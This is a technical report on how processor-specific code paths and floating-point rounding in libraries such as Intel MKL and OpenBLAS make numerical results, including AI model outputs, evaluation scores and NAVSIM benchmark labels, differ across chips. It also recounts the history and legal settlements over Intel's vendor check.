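# Processor-dependent code in numerical libraries and the reproducibility of AI safety evaluations across chips

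## Why do two chips give different answers to the same sum?

Numerical libraries are collections of ready-made routines for heavy arithmetic, such as multiplying large matrices. Many libraries, including Intel's Math Kernel Library (MKL), contain several versions of each routine for different processors and pick one when the program runs. The versions compute the same quantity, but the last digits of their results can differ. AI models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs) and other accelerators, which are chips specialised for the arithmetic these models use, and the software for those chips picks routines in a similar way. The same model can therefore answer the same question differently on two machines. This matters for evaluations, which test what a model can do and whether it behaves safely, because a model may be tested on a different machine from the one that runs it for the public.

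### Rounding

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation. Each number has a sign, an exponent that sets its size and a significand that holds its digits. Because the significand has a fixed length, a format can represent only some numbers exactly, and the hardware rounds the rest to a nearby number that it can represent. FP32, a 32-bit format, has a 24-bit significand, equivalent to about 7 decimal digits. BF16, a 16-bit format from the research group Google Brain, covers almost the same range of sizes with an 8-bit significand, equivalent to 2 to 3 decimal digits. BF16 is popular for AI models because it uses half as much memory as FP32.

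The gaps between neighbouring BF16 numbers widen as the numbers grow. *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic?* (Higham, 2020) gives 65,280, 65,536 and 66,048 as consecutive values. Between 256 and 512 the gap is 2, so BF16 can represent 256 and 258 but not 257.

Now add 256, 1 and 1 in BF16, from left to right. The first addition gives 257, exactly halfway between two neighbours, and the usual rule for ties picks the one whose last binary digit is 0, which is 256. Adding the other 1 runs into the same tie, and the total stays at 256. If the two 1s go first, they make 2, and 256 + 2 is 258 with no rounding at all:

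(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.

Floating-point addition, unlike ordinary addition, is not associative, so the way the terms are grouped can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, where the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small terms first gives a sum just large enough to round the total up to that number, but adding them to 1 one at a time leaves 1, because each is rounded away. In FP32 both orders give the same answer.

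Two chips can give different answers to the same sum without either being faulty. Almost all mainstream processors follow IEEE 754, a standard that specifies the result of each single addition or multiplication to the last bit. The chipmaker NVIDIA notes in its guide *Floating Point and IEEE 754 Compliance for NVIDIA GPUs* that the same sequence of standard operations gives the same result on any system that supports the standard. Their answers can differ when the chips carry out different sequences of operations, or use operations that the standard does not cover.

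The 256 example also exaggerates what happens in practice. *Numerical accuracy* (2021), a documentation page for the widely used AI framework PyTorch, explains that matrix routines for 16-bit numbers usually keep the running total in FP32 and round to BF16 at the end. In FP32, 256 + 1 + 1 is 258 in either order. Totals can still differ in the last FP32 digits, but the final rounding normally removes the difference. If the exact total is very close to 257, however, one order of addition may give 256.99997 and another 257.00003, which round to 256 and 258 in BF16.

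If totals are spread evenly between the BF16 numbers, two results one FP32 step apart will land on opposite sides of a halfway point about once in 65,000 cases. That is rare for one sum, but a model with a few billion parameters computes about a million sums for every piece of a word it writes. Some GPUs also round partial totals to 16 bits to save time, and PyTorch allows this for BF16 by default.

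### How the order comes to differ

Matrix multiplication consists of dot products, each of which multiplies two lists of numbers pair by pair and adds up the products. The lists can contain thousands of numbers, and the order in which a routine adds the products, called its reduction order, depends on the hardware.

One reason is vector width. Vector instructions apply one operation to several numbers at once. A 256-bit register holds eight FP32 numbers, so fast code keeps eight subtotals (the first collects terms 1, 9, 17 and so on) and combines them at the end. A 512-bit register holds sixteen, so the terms are grouped differently, which can change the answer. For this reason, the compiler in Matt Godbolt's test in *When SIMD Fails* (2025) vectorised a sum of integers but added floating-point numbers one at a time until he explicitly allowed it to regroup them. Numerical libraries regroup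 anyway because it is faster, and the width they use depends on which processor they detect.

Fused multiply-add changes the number of roundings but not the order of operations. A processor can compute a × b + c as a multiplication and then an addition, rounding after each, or as one fused instruction that rounds once. In NVIDIA's decimal example, with five digits of precision and x = 1.0008, computing x² − 1 in two steps gives 0.0016000, while the fused version gives 0.0016006, which is closer to the exact 0.00160064. Compilers fuse where they can, but their choices differ between hardware, as Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) note in *OPEN-1B*, a project to make the training of a language model fully checkable.

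Splitting work among cores also changes the order of addition. One core might add four products as ((p₁ + p₂) + p₃) + p₄, while two cores would each add half and then combine their results, giving (p₁ + p₂) + (p₃ + p₄). A GPU may use 128 threads on a block of data where a CPU uses four in total, and every change in the number of threads changes the grouping. Intel's *Developer Guide* for MKL lists the number of threads, the choice of code path and the alignment of data in memory among the things that alter the order of operations. *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) reports tests of image-recognition networks on 64 CPU platforms and traces differences between CPUs to both vector width and core count.

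On GPUs, the hardware determines part of the order in which numbers are added. NVIDIA's chips have matrix units, called tensor cores, that add a whole block of products in one step. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that on the A100, a data-centre GPU, a block is eight BF16 products plus the running total. The unit aligns the terms, cuts off the bits that do not fit and adds what is left. IEEE 754 does not govern this procedure, and the details change from one chip generation to the next. Language models also need exponentials and square roots, which GPUs compute with approximation circuits that vary by generation too. GPU libraries also choose, partly according to the chip, among many kernels, the low-level routines for operations such as matrix multiplication.

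In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) computed the trace of AᵀB for two 100-by-100 matrices, one filled with 0.02 and the other with 0.005. This amounts to adding up 10,000 products of 0.0001 each, so the exact answer is 1. In FP32, an NVIDIA A100 returned 0.99999994, and an H100, from the following generation, returned 0.99999905. FP32 numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, so the A100's result was one step below 1 and the H100's was sixteen steps below. Neither 0.02 nor 0.005 has an exact binary form, but both chips started with the same small error, so the difference between their results arose in the arithmetic that followed.

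The same thing happens with less artificial inputs. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used NVIDIA's own library to run seven matrix multiplications in FP32 on three GPUs of different designs, the A100, H100 and L40S. None of the seven gave bit-identical results on all three chips. Where two chips disagreed, 88 to 99% of the output numbers differed, by at most five millionths of the output's scale.

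### From sums to evaluations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes the text so far through many layers of matrix multiplication and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Under greedy decoding, also called temperature 0, the software always picks the token with the highest logit. Under sampling, it converts the logits into probabilities and draws a token at random, and the temperature sets how strongly the draw favours tokens with high logits. The software then adds the new token to the text and repeats the process.

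Greedy decoding involves no randomness, so identical logits would always give identical text, but hardware can change the logits. Wimbauer and colleagues asked one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. On an A100, the model gave "No" a probability of 62%. On an H100, "Yes" and "No" each had a probability of 50%, and on an H100 with a different inference engine (the software that runs the model), "Yes" led with 56%. The attention software also differed between the A100 and H100 runs, so the example shows how much a whole system can affect an answer, but not how much of that effect is due to the chip.

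Capability evaluations, or benchmarks, measure what a model can do. They typically use a fixed set of questions with known answers, such as the AIME'24 mathematics competition problems, and the score is the share that the model gets right. Researchers either report one run under greedy decoding or average several sampled runs. Safety evaluations measure how a model behaves, such as whether it helps with a harmful request or refuses. They often have no answer key, and a second language model frequently labels or grades each reply as the judge. The judge also adds variation. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that its judge's scores can shift slightly on a re-run because the judge's provider, Anthropic, does not guarantee identical outputs even at temperature 0.

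Most evaluations produce a figure for the whole test set, such as a percentage or a failure rate. Individual answers can change between chips while that figure stays about the same, if the changes in one direction roughly cancel those in the other.

### What counts as the same result

Whether a result carries over to another chip depends on what has to match, and people use "reproducible" for at least three different things.

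Determinism means getting the same result every time on the same machine with the same setup. GPUs are more deterministic than their reputation suggests. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and gets bit-identical results every time. Cankaya got identical bits from whole language models when the GPU model, software versions, number format and division of work were all held constant. Two A100 cards at different cloud providers also gave identical results, which is evidence against manufacturing flaws as the cause of the differences. The exceptions were certain compressed-model kernels that add partial sums to the total in whatever order the sums finish. People who use a model over the internet see much less determinism, because the server processes many requests together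 and the changing batch size can alter the reduction order.

Bitwise reproducibility means getting exactly the same bits on different machines. Donaghy and colleagues stress that determinism does not imply it, because a program can produce the same bits on every run on one GPU and still produce different bits on another model of GPU. The A100 and the H100 give different results for a sum whose correct answer is 1, and PyTorch does not guarantee bitwise reproducibility across platforms. Terms vary between sources. Schlögl and colleagues call agreement across platforms "consistency", and Intel's *Numerical Reproducibility* uses "run-to-run bitwise reproducible" for what this report calls determinism.

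Statistical reproducibility requires only that scores or failure rates agree across machines within a stated margin of error. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) considers it the right standard for evaluations that use sampling, and reserves exact replay for jobs such as debugging or forensic audits. It also describes an intermediate level, where the wording may change but correctness or safety must stay within a threshold set for the task. *Probing and Steering*, the safety study with the variable judge, claims statistical reproducibility for its main measurements, which it says should fall within the published confidence intervals on a different GPU, though the final digits and the exact wording of generated text may differ.

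The margin needed depends on how much the score varies between identical runs. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) tested a safety audit that grades models from 0 to 100. For models with their safeguards intact, the score from a single run typically differed by 8.3 points from the score over ten runs. With nine runs the difference fell to 0.9 points, though this somewhat understates the error because the nine came from the same ten. On an audit like that, a five-point gap between two chips after one run on each would be weak evidence that the hardware affected the score.

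## How does a library choose its code for a processor?

Intel and AMD both make x86 processors, which share a core set of instructions. Newer models add more, mostly instructions that work on wider vectors. SSE2 instructions process 128 bits at a time, AVX2 256 and AVX-512 512. A program crashes if it uses an instruction that its processor lacks. If it uses only the core set, it runs on any x86 processor but misses much of the speed of a modern one.

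Libraries such as MKL carry several versions of each routine, a technique called function multi-versioning. The software chooses one version in a step called dispatch, and the version that runs is called the code path.

### Asking the processor

A program on an x86 chip uses an instruction called CPUID to identify the processor. It puts a number in one of the processor's registers to select what CPUID returns, executes the instruction and reads the result from four registers.

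For the number 0, the processor returns a twelve-character vendor string that identifies its maker. Intel's chips return "GenuineIntel" and AMD's return "AuthenticAMD". For the number 1, the processor returns its family and model numbers and a set of feature flags, which are single bits that show whether it supports particular instructions, such as SSE2. For the number 7, it returns the flags for AVX2 and AVX-512. A careful program also checks that the operating system preserves the wide vector registers when it switches between tasks, because otherwise the program cannot safely use them.

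The dispatcher compares this information with a table of the versions it has and stores the address of the best match. Later calls go straight to that address, so the check happens only once and adds almost no running time. Some libraries choose a version when the program loads, and others when it first calls a routine.

The simplest dispatcher looks only at the features:

```
features = cpuid_features()

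if "AVX512" in features:
    multiply = multiply_avx512
elif "AVX2" in features:
    multiply = multiply_avx2
else:
    multiply = multiply_generic
```

Another design tests the vendor before anything else:

```
features = cpuid_features()

if cpuid_vendor() != "GenuineIntel":
    multiply = multiply_generic
elif "AVX512" in features:
    multiply = multiply_avx512
elif "AVX2" in features:
    multiply = multiply_avx2
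else:
    multiply = multiply_generic
```

On an AMD chip with AVX2, the feature test selects `multiply_avx2`, but the vendor test selects `multiply_generic`, even though the chip could run the AVX2 version.

### Dispatch in four kinds of software

Compilers such as GCC can generate the dispatcher. The programmer marks a function with a list of targets, for example AVX2 and a default, and the compiler produces a version for each target and a dispatcher that picks between them. On Linux, the dispatcher runs when the system links the function into the program, either at loading or at the first call. It selects a version based on the processor's features unless the programmer has listed particular processor models.

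NumPy, the standard Python package for numerical arrays, does much the same for its own routines. It reads the feature flags when a program imports it and chooses code based on those flags, not the vendor. Users can turn off individual features with an environment variable, a setting that programs read from the operating system.

For matrix multiplication, though, NumPy uses a separate library that implements BLAS, a standard set of linear-algebra routines. BLAS libraries share routine names, so they are interchangeable, and the same NumPy script may use OpenBLAS on one computer and MKL on another. A single program can therefore contain two dispatchers that follow different rules.

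OpenBLAS is open source and has kernels tuned for particular processor designs. Builds meant for general distribution include kernel sets for many Intel and AMD designs. When the library loads, it reads the processor's vendor, family, model and features, and selects a set. A vendor check slows a rival's chip only if it selects slow code for that chip. OpenBLAS also checks the vendor, but on an AMD chip it selects kernels chosen with AMD chips in mind.

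MKL has separate code paths for successive generations of Intel's instruction sets. Intel's current guide lists ten, from SSE4.2 to AVX10. On an Intel processor, MKL automatically uses the best path the processor supports, except for AVX10, which users must enable. Users can also select an older path, for instance to run the SSE4.2 code on a chip with AVX2.

### The vendor check in MKL

Agner Fog, who writes manuals on software optimisation, is the best-known critic of Intel's dispatching. In *Intel's "cripple AMD" function* (Fog, 2009), he reported that programs built with Intel's compiler or libraries checked for the vendor string "GenuineIntel" as well as for supported instructions. If the processor had a different string, the programs in most cases ran the slowest version of the code available. Many programmers did not know their software contained this check.

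Fog had complained to Intel in January 2007. Intel's engineers replied that their dispatcher aimed for the best results on both Intel and AMD processors, except that version 9 of the compiler didn't use SSE3 on AMD chips because AMD had added it after Intel developed the compiler. They said version 10 would fix this. But in 2009 Fog found that version 11.1 still didn't use SSE3 on AMD chips, or even the older SSE and SSE2.

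The engineers had a better argument for checking more than features. Fog had noticed that the dispatcher also tested for specific models, and that it would not recognise a future Intel processor with a family number other than 6. The engineers confirmed that this was deliberate. Intel preferred to enable its optimised code only after verifying that it worked on each new processor, from Intel or AMD, even if support for new chips came later as a result. On this account, Intel was optimising for the processor models it knew, which did not include AMD's.

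Fog doubted this because developers would then have to recompile and redistribute their programs whenever Intel released a new processor. But when he ran an old program on Intel's newest chips, it still took the fast path. He attributed this to Intel numbering the new chips so that older software would misidentify them as known models.

His tests on other makers' chips are stronger evidence because they changed only the vendor name. Processors from VIA, a small Taiwanese maker, let users rewrite the vendor string. Fog's 2019 digest, also titled *Intel's "cripple AMD" function*, reports that software built with Intel's tools ran faster on a VIA chip once the chip identified itself as "GenuineIntel". Faking the string also sped up the mathematics packages Mathematica, Mathcad and Matlab. Fog also found the check in a library published by AMD, because AMD had built the library with Intel's Fortran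 compiler.

These tests show that the fast code could run on chips for which Intel had never tuned it, and that the vendor string had prevented it from doing so. They don't show that Intel had verified the code on those chips, or that it had any duty to. One reader of Fog's blog argued in 2010 that Intel could hardly be required to optimise for a competitor's processor when it might not know how that processor worked internally.

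### The settlements

Two legal cases touched on the vendor check, and neither ended with a ban on it.

AMD had sued Intel in 2005, mainly over discounts and other sales practices. The *Settlement Agreement Between Advanced Micro Devices Inc. and Intel Corporation* (2009) ended the dispute with a $1.25 billion payment and no admission of liability. One clause forbade Intel to put any "Artificial Performance Impairment" into its products. The term covered engineering or design decisions by Intel that degraded an AMD product, were not a consequence of some benefit to an Intel product, and were intended to degrade the AMD product.

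The definition excluded a "failure to act", and under the clause Intel had no obligation to optimise anything for AMD. Fog initially thought the clause would force Intel to change its dispatcher. But Intel could describe the slow path on AMD chips as a failure to optimise, which the agreement allowed. The restrictions lasted ten years and ended in November 2019.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) filed its own complaint in December 2009. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2010), the Commission alleged that Intel had changed its compiler in 2003, shortly before AMD released its Opteron processor, in a way that slowed software on non-Intel chips. Customers blamed the chips for the slowdown. Several publishers of processor benchmarks had built their tests with Intel's compiler, so their scores overstated Intel's advantage, and Intel promoted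 those scores as realistic.

The case ended with the FTC's *Decision and Order* of October 2010, in which Intel again did not admit to breaking the law. The order defined compilers to include libraries such as MKL. Intel had to tell customers that its compilers "may or may not optimize to the same degree for non-Intel microprocessors". If they made full use of an instruction set only on Intel chips, even though other companies' chips also supported it, Intel had to disclose that and name the instruction set. It also had to offer up to $10 million in total to customers who had relied on its statements and wanted to rebuild their software with another company's compiler.

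The order did forbid design changes that hurt a competitor's product without benefiting Intel's own, but only for processors and graphics chips. For compilers and libraries, it relied on disclosure. A member of the public, Yuhong Bao, had asked the FTC to prohibit optimisations that depend on a CPU ID check. Donald Clark (2010), the FTC's secretary, replied that such checks can have legitimate reasons and that informed customers could choose a compiler that did not discriminate. The order expired on 29 October 2020.

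### How much speed the check cost

For years, AMD users could bypass the check by setting the environment variable `MKL_DEBUG_CPU_TYPE` to 5, which made MKL use its AVX2 code. Intel removed the variable in MKL 2020 Update 1. Fog heard rumours that Matlab would stay on the previous version for the sake of customers with AMD computers.

In *Intel MKL on AMD Zen*, Daniël de Kok (2020) looked at what the newer MKL did instead. He multiplied matrices with 4,000 rows and columns on a Ryzen 3700X, an eight-core AMD Zen processor, and measured speed in GFLOP/s (billions of floating-point operations per second).

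In double precision (64-bit numbers), MKL reached 383 GFLOP/s. A profiler, which records where a program spends its time, showed that MKL spent most of its time in a kernel with "zen" in its name. Intel had begun to write code for AMD's chips, and de Kok guessed that this was why Intel had removed the variable.

Single precision (FP32) had no Zen kernel yet, and MKL reached only 237 GFLOP/s. That is suspiciously slow. Single precision should be roughly twice as fast as double, because a vector register holds twice as many 32-bit numbers as 64-bit ones.

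De Kok traced the choice to a function named `mkl_serv_intel_cpu_true`, which checks whether the processor is made by Intel. He wrote a replacement that always returned 1 (true) and had the system load it ahead of MKL's own version. Single-precision speed rose from 237 to 852 GFLOP/s, about 3.6 times as fast, and the profiler now showed an AVX2 kernel. Double-precision speed rose by only 12%, to 430 GFLOP/s, which suggests that the Zen kernel was already close to the best MKL could do on that chip.

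The test covers one machine and one version of MKL, but neither changed during the test, so the difference comes from the check.

Sigma2's *Using MKL efficiently*, a guide from Norway's national supercomputing service, reports a similar effect on a larger system, a 128-core AMD node of the supercomputer Betzy. The node ran HPL, a benchmark that solves a large system of linear equations in double precision and is used to rank the Top500 supercomputers. It reached 1.29 trillion operations per second by default and 2.79 trillion with de Kok's trick. This speedup is much larger than de Kok's in double precision, so Sigma2 may have used a version of MKL without the Zen kernel, though the guide doesn't give the version.

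Sigma2 also tried selecting a code path by hand while the trick was active. Selecting AVX, the predecessor of AVX2, lowered the speed to 2.09 trillion, so the manual setting took effect on an AMD chip once MKL treated the chip as an Intel one.

### oneMKL on AMD processors now

Intel now calls the library oneMKL. It runs on AMD processors, and in recent tests its double-precision speed was in the same range as that of competing libraries. Those tests did not cover single precision, where de Kok found the large gap. Intel has not made clear whether the vendor check still determines which code runs.

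Intel's current guide describes automatic dispatch only for Intel processors and doesn't specify which code path an AMD chip gets. According to the guide, the setting for choosing a path by hand "is not available on non-Intel processors", so the library still treats Intel and non-Intel processors differently for at least one purpose.

In 2022, Fog asked about MKL on Intel's support forum. His preliminary tests suggested that it had become faster on non-Intel processors, and he had noticed that the notice required by the FTC was gone from the manual. Intel replied that many of the library's optimisations apply to both Intel and non-Intel processors, but that performance on non-Intel processors "can vary". Fog then asked directly whether the functions still ran different code depending on the vendor string, but the thread contains no answer from Intel.

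Both settlements had expired, so Intel could drop the notice without changing any code. Fog assumed they were still in force, so he took the missing notice as a possible sign that Intel had removed the check. The general disclaimer that replaced the notice, "Performance varies by use, configuration and other factors", has the revision number 20201201. If that is a date, Intel revised the wording about a month after the FTC's order ended.

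Users' reports from that year conflict with Fog's first impression. *AMD BLAS/LAPACK Optimization in 2022* (2022), a guide from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, still described MKL as checking for an Intel chip and forcing much slower routines on others. In the forum thread, the user Gil Moses compared MKL 2022.1 with a pre-2020 version run with the old variable set. With 15 audio plugins running on an AMD machine, his audio program's load meter showed 85% with the new library and 50% with the old one. He cautioned that the meter did not show actual processor use.

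In his August 2022 update to the digest, Fog reported that Intel's libraries still contained two dispatchers, one that checks the processor's features and one that checks its vendor. In the subset of functions he tested, the first ran when he used a non-Intel compiler or Intel's new compiler with suitable settings. He was less certain about MKL than about Intel's other libraries.

Later reports are more favourable. In *Is MKL performance on AMD no longer crippled?*, a thread on the Julia programming language's forum, a user found MKL 2024.1 "very reasonable" on one virtual core of a fourth-generation EPYC, AMD's server processor. Another user objected that MKL handled small matrices badly when it used many threads, but a third disputed this. Intel's *oneMKL Release Notes* (2024) also list a fix to some BLAS functions on AMD hardware under Windows.

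The most detailed recent figures come from another Julia thread, *AOCL (not MKL) acceleration on AMD Ryzen CPU's* (2025). A user ran double-precision matrix multiplication on a twelve-core Ryzen 9 3900X with MKL, OpenBLAS and AOCL, which is AMD's own library. These are some of the speeds in GFLOP/s:

| Matrix size | MKL | AOCL | OpenBLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 | 222 | 147 | 78 |
| 768 × 768 | 411 | 392 | 301 |
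| 1024 × 1024 | 247 | 470 | 286 |
| 4096 × 4096 | 362 | 489 | 261 |

Of the nine matrix sizes the user tested, MKL was the fastest of the three libraries at three and the slowest only at 1024 × 1024. When the same user inverted matrices with 5,000 rows, MKL and AOCL both took about 2.2 seconds and OpenBLAS took about 2.7. An AMD owner who used MKL for this work would lose little or no speed compared with OpenBLAS at most sizes, but could lose a quarter or more compared with AOCL on large multiplications.

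MKL may not have been running its best code when these figures were measured. De Kok had measured 383 GFLOP/s in double precision on eight cores of the same generation, compared with 362 on twelve cores here, although the operating system, benchmark and thread settings differed.

A library's maker doesn't reliably predict its speed on Intel's chips either. In *Performance Reporting of Mathematical Library Installations with LAAB*, Sankaran and Bientinesi (2026) timed double-precision multiplication on one core of an Intel Skylake processor. Several versions of MKL and OpenBLAS performed about equally well, but AOCL was clearly slower. They see this as a reason to re-examine how the computing centre had built and configured AOCL and, if necessary, to report the problem to AMD.

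Engineers still come across the old advice and can't tell whether it applies to them. In June 2026, Christiaan Klaij asked the mailing list of PETSc, a package for scientific computing, how much the problem in de Kok's post would slow PETSc down on AMD machines (*using intel mkl for optimized blas/lapack on amd nodes*, 2026). The answer depends on the routine, the number format and the version of MKL. Sankaran and Bientinesi recommend that every performance report state the exact library version, how the library was built and the processor type it was built for.

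## Do CPU code paths change results that matter?

A different code path usually changes only the last digits of a result, and few benchmark scores depend on those digits. The clearest exception so far is a driving benchmark, where one OpenBLAS kernel changed about half of the values in a typical scene.

### MKL's reproducibility mode

Some of MKL's multi-threaded algorithms may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, even when users select the code path by hand. MKL therefore has a mode, Conditional Numerical Reproducibility (CNR), that fixes the order of operations as well as the code path (Intel, *Obtaining Numerically Reproducible Results*, 2025).

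The environment variable `MKL_CBWR` turns the mode on and selects a path. According to Intel's *Getting Started with Conditional Numerical Reproducibility*, the value `AVX2` makes MKL return the same results on every Intel processor that supports AVX2, if the number of threads stays the same. `AUTO` lets the normal dispatcher choose the path and fixes only how MKL divides the work and combines the partial results. That makes results repeatable on one machine, but two processors may still run different paths and give different results.

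AMD processors can use only MKL's `AUTO` and `COMPATIBLE` settings. `COMPATIBLE` runs SSE2 code on any maker's chip and avoids two instructions that compute approximate reciprocals and square roots, presumably because makers may implement these approximations differently. Anyone who needs MKL to give the same bits on Intel and AMD machines must therefore run both with 128-bit vectors, a quarter the width of AVX-512's.

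Intel warns that restricting MKL to one code path can cut its speed by more than half, and notes that matrix multiplication nearly doubled in speed when processors with AVX2 arrived. Even `AUTO` can reduce speed by 10 to 20%, because MKL can't use algorithms that don't preserve the order of operations.

Intel's *Reproducibility Conditions* (2025) also lists conditions for the guarantee. Users who move a program between processors should set the number of threads explicitly and stop MKL from adjusting it during the run. The guarantee does not cover programs that use Threading Building Blocks, one of the two systems MKL can use to manage threads. A strict mode removes the requirement for a fixed thread count, but only for a few routines (matrix multiplications and one kind of equation solver) and only on the AVX2 and AVX-512 paths. Intel recommends aligning data in memory for speed, but the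 mode also works with unaligned data.

Intel's *Specifying Code Branches* (2025) explains that MKL switches to `AUTO` without a warning if someone requests a path that the processor doesn't support. On a cluster with a few older machines, a user who sets `AVX512` everywhere could get different results from those machines without knowing why.

Intel still maintains the mode. In its release notes, Intel (2026) lists a speed improvement for one of its solvers under CNR and says it will remove its SSE4.2 optimisations in a future release. Anyone who relies on that path to match old results may then have to keep an old copy of the library.

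### Image classifiers

The mode shows that Intel's customers care about the last digits, but it doesn't show how often those digits affect a conclusion. Schlögl and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on that for neural networks. They ran the same trained image classifiers on the same images using 75 machines, 11 of them with GPUs, and compared the probabilities each classifier assigned to the possible labels. The machines produced up to 26 different sets of probabilities, and the CPUs alone produced between 3 and 16, depending on the classifier. Repeated runs on the same CPU always produced the same probabilities.

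To find out what separated the CPUs, the researchers took one classifier and ran it on every type of dual-core x86 machine that Google's cloud offered. They also recorded which vector instructions each processor reported through CPUID. The nine processor generations fell into five groups:

- Intel Sandy Bridge and Ivy Bridge, which lack AVX2
- Intel Haswell and Broadwell, which have AVX2
- Intel Skylake and Cascade Lake, which add AVX-512
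- Intel Ice Lake, which has further AVX-512 instructions
- AMD Rome and Milan

The Intel groups closely match the chips' instruction sets, but the AMD group is harder to interpret. Rome and Milan support AVX2, as Intel's Haswell and Broadwell do, yet their results differed from those of the Intel chips. The AMD chips also have some 128-bit instructions that Intel's lack, and Schlögl and colleagues could not tell whether those instructions or more general differences in AMD's designs caused the different results.

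The groups also depended on the number of cores. With four cores, Ice Lake gave the same results as Skylake. With sixteen, every Intel generation from Haswell onwards gave the same results. According to the researchers, each core's share of the work became too small to fill the wider vectors, so the newer chips stopped using them.

Even two chips of the same generation can give different results. *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines* (Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme, 2021) reports an earlier test of nine processors, in which two Broadwell chips gave the same results on a handwritten-digit classifier but different results on two other classifiers.

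These differences rarely changed the label that a classifier assigned to a natural image. A classifier outputs the label with the highest probability, so a tiny change matters only when two labels are almost tied. Accuracy scores therefore did not reveal the differences between machines. Most of the exceptions were deliberate. In separate work, the same group constructed artificial images so close to the boundary between two labels that the result depended on which machine ran the classifier.

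When the researchers converted one classifier from single to double precision, the number of groups in that test fell from nine to four. The remaining differences correlated with the number of cores.

Many small devices run networks whose values are stored as 8-bit integers. Adding integers involves no rounding, so the total is the same in any order, as long as the running total fits in the bits allotted to it. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, found that with 8-bit integers, all the code paths they tested on ARM processors gave identical results. Chen (2026), in *The Integer Alibi*, calculates that a 32-bit total cannot overflow with fewer than about 131,000 products. But Chen points out that oneDNN, a library of neural-network routines, uses a 16-bit intermediate total on x86 chips without certain newer instructions.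 If that total gets too large, it stays at its maximum, so a code path can change an integer result too.

### The NAVSIM labels

Schlögl and colleagues tested only image classifiers, with one version of the AI framework TensorFlow. A study from September 2026 found much larger differences in another kind of program.

*NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of the same name for software that plans a self-driving car's path. The benchmark simulates the car following a proposed path through a recorded traffic scene for about four seconds, then scores the outcome. Other road users do not react to the car. A 2024 competition based on the benchmark attracted 463 entries from 143 teams.

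The same scoring code can also produce training data. One planning model, GTRS-Dense, learns from a published file of labels for 103,288 scenes. The file gives nine values for each of 16,384 candidate paths, or 147,456 values per scene. Some of the nine record whether the car avoids collisions, stays in its lane or obeys traffic lights. Seven of the nine can only be 0 (fail), ½ or 1 (pass).

In *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how labels are affected by a NAVSIM rule that excuses a path for failing a test if the human driver in the recording failed it too. To do this, they had to regenerate the published file. On an Intel Broadwell processor, they reproduced 103,278 of the 103,288 scenes exactly. Eight of the ten exceptions came from leftover traffic-light data in a cache, and the other two differed only in the last digit.

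They then ran the same code with the same settings on Sapphire Rapids, a newer generation of Intel server processors, and reproduced none of the 4,992 scenes they tried.

In the median scene, 51.5% of the entries differed from the published file, and in the worst scene 77.7% did. Each of the nine columns also contained at least one entry that had moved all the way from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Zero matches alone could have resulted from trivial differences, since one changed digit among 147,456 entries is enough to prevent a match.

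The median shows that such changes were common. Two of the nine columns, with 22% of the entries, can hold fractions other than ½. Even if every entry in those two columns changed, at least another 29% of the median scene's entries must have changed in the other seven, where the smallest possible change is half a point.

Three runs of the same 52 scenes on Sapphire Rapids gave identical bits, and results from two different models of Sapphire Rapids processor matched. A researcher with only that kind of machine could have repeated the calculation many times without seeing any sign of a problem.

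### Tracing the difference to one kernel

NumPy comes with its own copy of OpenBLAS, which selects a different kernel set on Sapphire Rapids than on Broadwell. Guo and colleagues overrode that choice in several ways and counted how many scenes then matched the published labels:

| Setting on Sapphire Rapids | Matching scenes |
|---|---|
| Default kernels ("Cooperlake") | 0 of 4,992 |
| NumPy's OpenBLAS uses the Broadwell choice | 4,991 of 4,992 |
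| All copies of OpenBLAS pinned, NumPy's own AVX-512 code off | 4,992 of 4,992 |
| NumPy's and SciPy's OpenBLAS use "SkylakeX" kernels | 260 of 260 |

The default Cooperlake kernels matched none of the same 260 scenes. The processor stayed the same throughout, so the hardware alone did not cause the mismatch. AVX-512 in general did not cause it either, because the SkylakeX kernels also use it.

The researchers traced the difference to the simulator by ruling out the steps before and after it. The simulator takes the candidate paths and calculates how the car would move, and a scorer then rates the simulated motion. On all 4,992 scenes, the paths that entered the simulator were identical to the last bit whether OpenBLAS used its default kernels or the pinned ones, so the difference arose later. To check the scorer, they took the simulator's output from Broadwell and scored it on Sapphire Rapids,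 which reproduced the published labels exactly. They did this for only eight scenes, but a faulty scorer would have had to get more than a million entries right by chance.

A NAVSIM user had already reported on the project's issue tracker in October 2024 that `np.linalg.pinv` gave different outputs for the same input on different machines. The function computes a pseudoinverse, a generalised matrix inverse that is useful for fitting a curve to data. Another user attributed the differences to the kernel OpenBLAS chooses on newer Intel chips, naming a Sapphire Rapids model, and recommended upgrading NumPy and rebuilding all the cached data.

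Guo and colleagues did not establish whether the Cooperlake kernels returned a slightly different answer, which the simulator then magnified, or a wrong one. Their other results make ordinary rounding look like an unlikely cause. When they replaced the pseudoinverse with either of two other methods on Broadwell, the human drivers' paths kept the same scores in all 103,288 scenes. One method's matrices differed from the originals by at most about one part in a trillion, so the simulator can evidently tolerate small differences. The SkylakeX result also suggests that rounding was not the cause, as does the advice to upgrade NumPy, since a newer version may include a corrected OpenBLAS.

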